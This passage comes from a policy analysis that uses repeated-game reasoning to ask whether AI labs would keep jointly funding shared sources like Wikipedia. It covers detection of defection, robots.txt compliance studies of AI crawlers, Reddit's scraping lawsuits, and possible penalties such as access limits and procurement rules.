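With *n* labs and a return per lab of *m*, cooperation holds if the discount factor is at least

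(1 − *m*) / ((*n* − 1) × *m*)

The top of the fraction is what a lab saves on each dollar it withholds, which is 60 cents when the return is 40 cents. The bottom is what the lab gets from the other four labs' dollars, 4 × $0.40 = $1.60, which it loses when they stop contributing. The result is 0.375, so a lab would defect only if it valued next year's dollar at less than about 38 cents, and few companies discount the future that heavily.

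### Why detection matters more than goodwill

The calculation assumes that the other labs notice the defection within a year. If they take four years, the defector gains $6 million a year for four years and starts to lose $10 million a year only in the fifth. Cooperation then holds only if the discount factor raised to the fourth power is at least 0.375, which means the discount factor must be at least about 0.78.

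Goodwill makes much less difference than quick detection. If the other labs take four years to notice that a lab has stopped giving, the discount factor needed to keep it giving is 0.78. Getting 10 cents' worth of satisfaction or good publicity from each dollar lowers that only to 0.75, while detection within a year, without any such benefit, lowers it to 0.375. If the others would never notice, the lab gives only if goodwill is worth at least 60 cents on the dollar.

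A lab that expects a 10% yearly return on its money has a discount factor of about 0.91, so it would keep paying even if detection took ten years. But this assumes the lab expects to still want the source by then. If there is a 30% chance each year that the source stops mattering to it, the effective discount factor falls to 0.64, and a three-year delay makes defection profitable. That risk is realistic for a site like Stack Overflow, where the number of new questions fell 99% in under four years.

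Rivalry between the labs makes cooperation harder too:

| Share of rivals' gains that a lab counts as its own loss | Return per lab | Factor needed if the others notice after one year | Factor needed if they notice after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.40 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 5% | $0.32 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 10% | $0.24 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 15% | $0.16 | No factor is enough | No factor is enough |

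At 10% rivalry, the company with a factor of 0.91 pays if the other companies would notice a defection within a year, and defects if they would take four years to notice.

### Ways to defect, and who would notice

Defection can take several forms, some of which break no rule at all.

| Form | Who could notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Never joining | Anyone, if the fund publishes its members | At once |
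| Leaving at renewal | The fund, and other labs if the list is up to date | When the contract ends |
| Crawling under another name | The host sees the traffic but may not know whose it is; researchers can sometimes trace it | Weeks to years |
| Buying scraped copies from a third party | The host, if it can trace its text; a court that orders disclosure | Often only in a lawsuit |
| Relying on old downloads | The lab's own staff | Possibly never |
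| Paying in credits for the lab's own products | The recipient, though only the lab knows what the credits cost it | At once, but the value is open to argument |

Old downloads are the hardest to police, because the licences of Wikipedia and Stack Overflow allow anyone to keep and use a copy. A lab that trains on last year's copy benefits from upkeep that others paid for, but the training leaves no trace on the host's servers. The websites' access rules don't help with resold copies either, because, as *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out, a site's robots.txt file covers only direct scraping.

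Outsiders are getting better at tracing how chatbots retrieve web pages. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites that showed each visiting program different details, such as whether a woman called Alice comes from New York or Los Angeles. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeatedly gave details shown to only one program, it had probably received them through that program.

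The method linked chatbots to several programs that their companies had not disclosed. Some chatbots also repeated details that only search engines' crawlers had seen. Companies can buy search results legitimately, so this doesn't prove wrongdoing, but it shows that a host's logs may not reveal who ends up using a page. The method is less useful for detecting whether a page was used in training, because a new page takes months to reach a model and may leave no recognisable trace in it.

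Even a lab that pays for every page it fetches can underpay. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer one user's question from a page they fetched for another. The host sees one request and can't tell how many answers used the page. PPC Land (2026) reports that in July 2026 Cloudflare began to move from charging per crawl towards paying publishers when an AI answer uses their content. This change helps only if the AI company honestly counts those uses.

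### How AI crawlers treat existing rules

The labs have no payment pact yet, so the closest evidence of whether one would defect is how AI companies treat robots.txt. Complying with it is also voluntary and means giving something up for others' benefit.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of whether crawlers obey the file. Researchers at Duke University put increasingly strict versions of it on one busy university website for two weeks each. One version asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the next asked most of them to stay within one part of the site, and the last asked most of them to stay out altogether. On average, 62% of the crawlers' behaviour fitted the request to wait, 31% the partial limit and 26% the full ban. The first figure probably overstates compliance, because some crawlers would have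 waited 30 seconds anyway.

| Program | Company | Had promised to obey | Requests within the partial limit | Requests that respected the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| PetalBot | Huawei | Yes | 64% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
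| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

The test covered only one site, and a low score isn't always the named company's fault. Kim and colleagues found signs that impostors had used the names of 18 well-known bots, though usually for only a few requests. Some crawlers also read robots.txt so rarely that they may have missed the change. Fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it at least once a week.

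According to Kim and colleagues, Liu and Savage (2024) found a similar result in an earlier, smaller test of seven AI crawlers, reported in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. The six crawlers whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt did so, and Bytespider, whose operator had made no promise, did not. A public promise therefore predicted behaviour fairly well, although Applebot is a clear exception in the later test.

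A lab can withdraw its promise to obey robots.txt. OpenAI removed that promise for ChatGPT-User from its documentation in December 2025, and now says the file may not apply because a person's question triggers the visit. Perplexity and Google take the same position on their own user-triggered programs, while Anthropic says all its bots obey the file.

In autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the programs that chatbots use to fetch web pages by asking the chatbots about pages on two websites the researchers controlled. Anthropic's program had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's program never requested the file. The researchers couldn't attribute any request for it to xAI's program, which presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent about six requests per question. The sites' robots.txt allowed everything, so the test couldn't catch a program breaking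 a ban, but a program that never reads the file can't follow it. xAI's documentation doesn't cover whether its program follows robots.txt.

Whether this counts as defection depends on the definition. The standard behind robots.txt sets out rules for crawlers and does not mention visits that a user triggers. OpenAI can say that it broke no rule, and a site owner can reply that the load on the server is the same. A funding pact would need to specify whether it covers retrieval, or its members could defect in the same way without admitting it.

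Figures from TollBit, a company that helps websites charge bots, suggest that compliance has worsened. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that the share of AI bots' requests that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reports that it reached 30% in the last quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits if publishers think robots.txt doesn't work, and it counts every visit to a forbidden page as a breach, whatever the operator's stated policy. Part of the rise may also come from sites banning more bots, since a bot can break only the rules that apply to it. Even so, the share rose about ninefold in a year, which is too large an increase to dismiss.

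### The lawsuits over scraping

Reddit, which sells access to its posts, has brought the best-known cases. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied posts to train Claude without permission. Reddit accuses Anthropic of breaking the site's user agreement, burdening its servers and competing unfairly, and cites about 100,000 bot visits. Anthropic said it disagreed and would defend itself vigorously.

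Anthropic moved Reddit's scraping case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in March 2026. Thompson wrote that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but her order decides only which court will hear the case. Anthropic's lawyer called Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain". By late September, Anthropic had not had to answer the claims on their merits.

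The case could matter beyond Reddit because fair use is a defence against copyright claims but not against claims for breach of contract. If Reddit wins, a site could enforce its terms of access against a lab even if users own all the content. Wikipedia could use such a ruling to protect its servers, but it could hardly use it to charge for text that its licence makes free to reuse.

In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, the data company SerpApi and two other firms in a federal court in Manhattan. It alleges that the data companies took Reddit posts from Google's search results and that Perplexity bought them. Reddit says it planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. SerpApi denies the allegations. Perplexity says it summarises and cites Reddit discussions but doesn't train models on them, so it has no use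 for a training licence.

The judge largely declined to dismiss Reddit's scraping case against Perplexity and SerpApi, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported the ruling on 3 August. The ruling lets Reddit continue but doesn't establish that its account is true. The case was still going in November, when Perplexity gave up its attempt to hire a law firm that had once represented Reddit (Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*).

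Some people who want healthy shared sources oppose Reddit's lawsuit against Perplexity. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) argues that the suit threatens everyone's access to public pages. Researchers and archivists also copy search results, so a broad ruling could affect them.

Cloudflare has made a similar accusation without going to court. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared identities to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page for a user isn't crawling. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Five months later Perplexity appeared on the public list of Wikimedia Enterprise customers, so a company can pay for access under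 one arrangement while others accuse it of evading theirs.

### Which labs have the most reason to defect

Companies that also run search engines or cloud services, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, gain the most from upkeep because better sources improve several of their products. All three publicly pay Wikimedia. Search companies are also the hardest to punish, because a site that blocks a crawler used for both search and AI may drop out of the search results. PPC Land reports that since 15 September 2026, a site that blocks training through Cloudflare also blocks mixed-purpose crawlers such as Google's by default. Many site owners will probably make an exception for Google because they need the visitors it sends.

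Labs that mainly sell models have no such hold over websites, so a host loses less by blocking their crawlers. They also sell to companies that care about legal risk. But many of them are short of time and cash, so they give less weight to future benefits, and a lab with a large private pool of user conversations may gain little from helping to maintain shared sources. Their record is mixed. Anthropic's crawlers follow robots.txt more closely than OpenAI's, yet neither company is on Wikimedia's public list, which includes Mistral and Perplexity.

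Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a harder time recovering what they pay for sources. If better sources improve such a model, other companies can host it and compete on price without having contributed. Losing access to the sources would also do the developer little harm, because the people who run the model fetch the material themselves. But the most open of these developers publish their training data, so outsiders can see exactly what they used. Pleias and Mistral both release open models and pay Wikimedia, which suggests that developers may contribute even when the commercial incentive is weak.

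A developer outside the payers' jurisdiction can ignore a court order or levy if it has no assets or sales there. No Chinese lab is on Wikimedia's list, and Bytespider complied poorly with robots.txt in both tests. But Huawei's crawler obeyed the full ban completely in the Duke test, while the crawler from Apple, a California company, mostly did not. Foreign developers that sell subscriptions locally also have revenue to lose. Developers that only publish model files abroad are the hardest to reach, and they often have the least money to contribute.

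### Would the others really stop paying?

Repeating the game deters a lab from defecting only if it believes the others would stop giving in response, and they may not want to. If one of the five labs leaves and the other four go on giving $10 million each, each of the four ends the year with $16 million. If the four also stop, each ends with $10 million. Stopping would cost the defector $16 million a year, but it would cost the four labs $24 million between them and harm the source and everyone else who uses it.

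| Labs that give | Each giver ends with | A giver that leaves ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Five | $20 million | $26 million, if the other four go on |
| Four | $16 million | $22 million, if the other three go on |
| Three | $12 million | $10 million, because the other two would stop |

If only two labs gave, each would get back 80 cents for every dollar it gave, so they would not continue. A group of three is therefore stable, since each member knows its departure would end the arrangement. The pact would probably shrink from five members to three and raise $30 million instead of $50 million, and the two labs outside would do best. In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett found the same pattern in models of environmental treaties, which countries can also leave while others keep cutting pollution.

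Some rivalry makes the threat more believable. At 10%, four labs would get back only 96 cents per dollar, so they would stop if the fifth left, which makes every member essential. But the pact is also worth much less to each of them, and at 15% it is worth nothing.

The labs could commit themselves in advance with a contract that suspends all payments whenever a member drops out. If the others notice within a year, a one-year suspension costs the defector about $9 million in present value at a discount factor of 0.9, more than the $6 million it gained. If they take four years to notice, the suspension also has to last four years. By then a source would have lost the engineers whose wages the fund paid, and it couldn't easily hire them back. The members would therefore be under strong pressure to waive the clause, and a defector would know that.

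### Penalties that fall on the defector alone

A penalty is more credible if it doesn't damage the source. If the other four labs keep paying whatever happens, a lab that withholds $10 million a year gains $6 million a year, so a lasting penalty has to cost it more than that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty must be about $6.7 million a year if it begins after one year, or $9.1 million if it begins after four. Slow detection matters less here than under the threat to stop paying, as long as somebody notices eventually.

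Loss of fast access is the most direct of these penalties. A host can cut off a paid feed or slow down a lab's requests without hurting other users. Petrillo and Müller describe the Wikimedia Foundation's plans for tiered access and for limits it can enforce across all its systems. Cloudflare makes a similar threat on a larger scale, calling the loss of trusted status across its network "a deterrent with teeth."

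Wikipedia can impose only a fairly small penalty on a lab that defects. A lab that loses the feed can still collect the text itself, which cost $2.5 million a year in the earlier example. That cost is enough to keep labs from dropping contracts at the present average of about $640,000, but not from leaving a pact with dues of $10 million. Blocking is also slow to take effect, since Seiden and colleagues found that chatbots went on using stored copies of sites that had blocked their crawlers. It can also reduce the host's own traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton, whose work PPC Land describes, found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

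Penalizing a lab that defects requires a way to identify it. Engineers are working on cryptographic signatures for bots, which would let a host check that a bot belongs to the company it names. Signatures can't reveal who runs an unsigned bot, but a host could give signed bots fast access and treat the rest with suspicion, which would give honest labs a reason to identify themselves.

Publishing a list of payers costs little and deals with the most visible forms of defection. If the list gave the amount and date of each member's last payment, with credits at a realistic cash value, other labs would see within weeks that a member had left or cut its contribution. A list wouldn't reveal disguised crawling or the use of old downloads. Bad publicity alone probably wouldn't be enough either, since it would deter a lab from skipping a $10 million payment only if the lab expected to lose at least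 $6 million in goodwill each year. Perplexity still seems to be among the better-known AI companies despite the accusations against it.

Procurement rules could make the list matter more. If governments and large companies bought AI services only from listed payers, a lab that lost 1% of its $10 billion in sales would give up $100 million in revenue, far more than its dues. Britain's central government set a precedent by requiring legal and sustainable timber from 2009, but no government appears to have a comparable rule for AI companies yet. Buyers have a free-rider problem too, because a department that turns down a cheaper chatbot pays the whole difference while everyone shares the better sources. A government whose schools and hospitals also benefit from Wikipedia has more reason to accept that cost than a private customer does. The rule would have to come from buyers, since labs that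 agreed among themselves to shut out a competitor could break competition law.

Courts can impose far larger costs than any of these. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equals about 180 years of Wikimedia Enterprise's revenue at its latest published level. But that claim was about pirated books. Taking Wikipedia's text and giving nothing back isn't piracy, so there are no grounds to sue a lab for it unless a law or contract creates a duty to pay.
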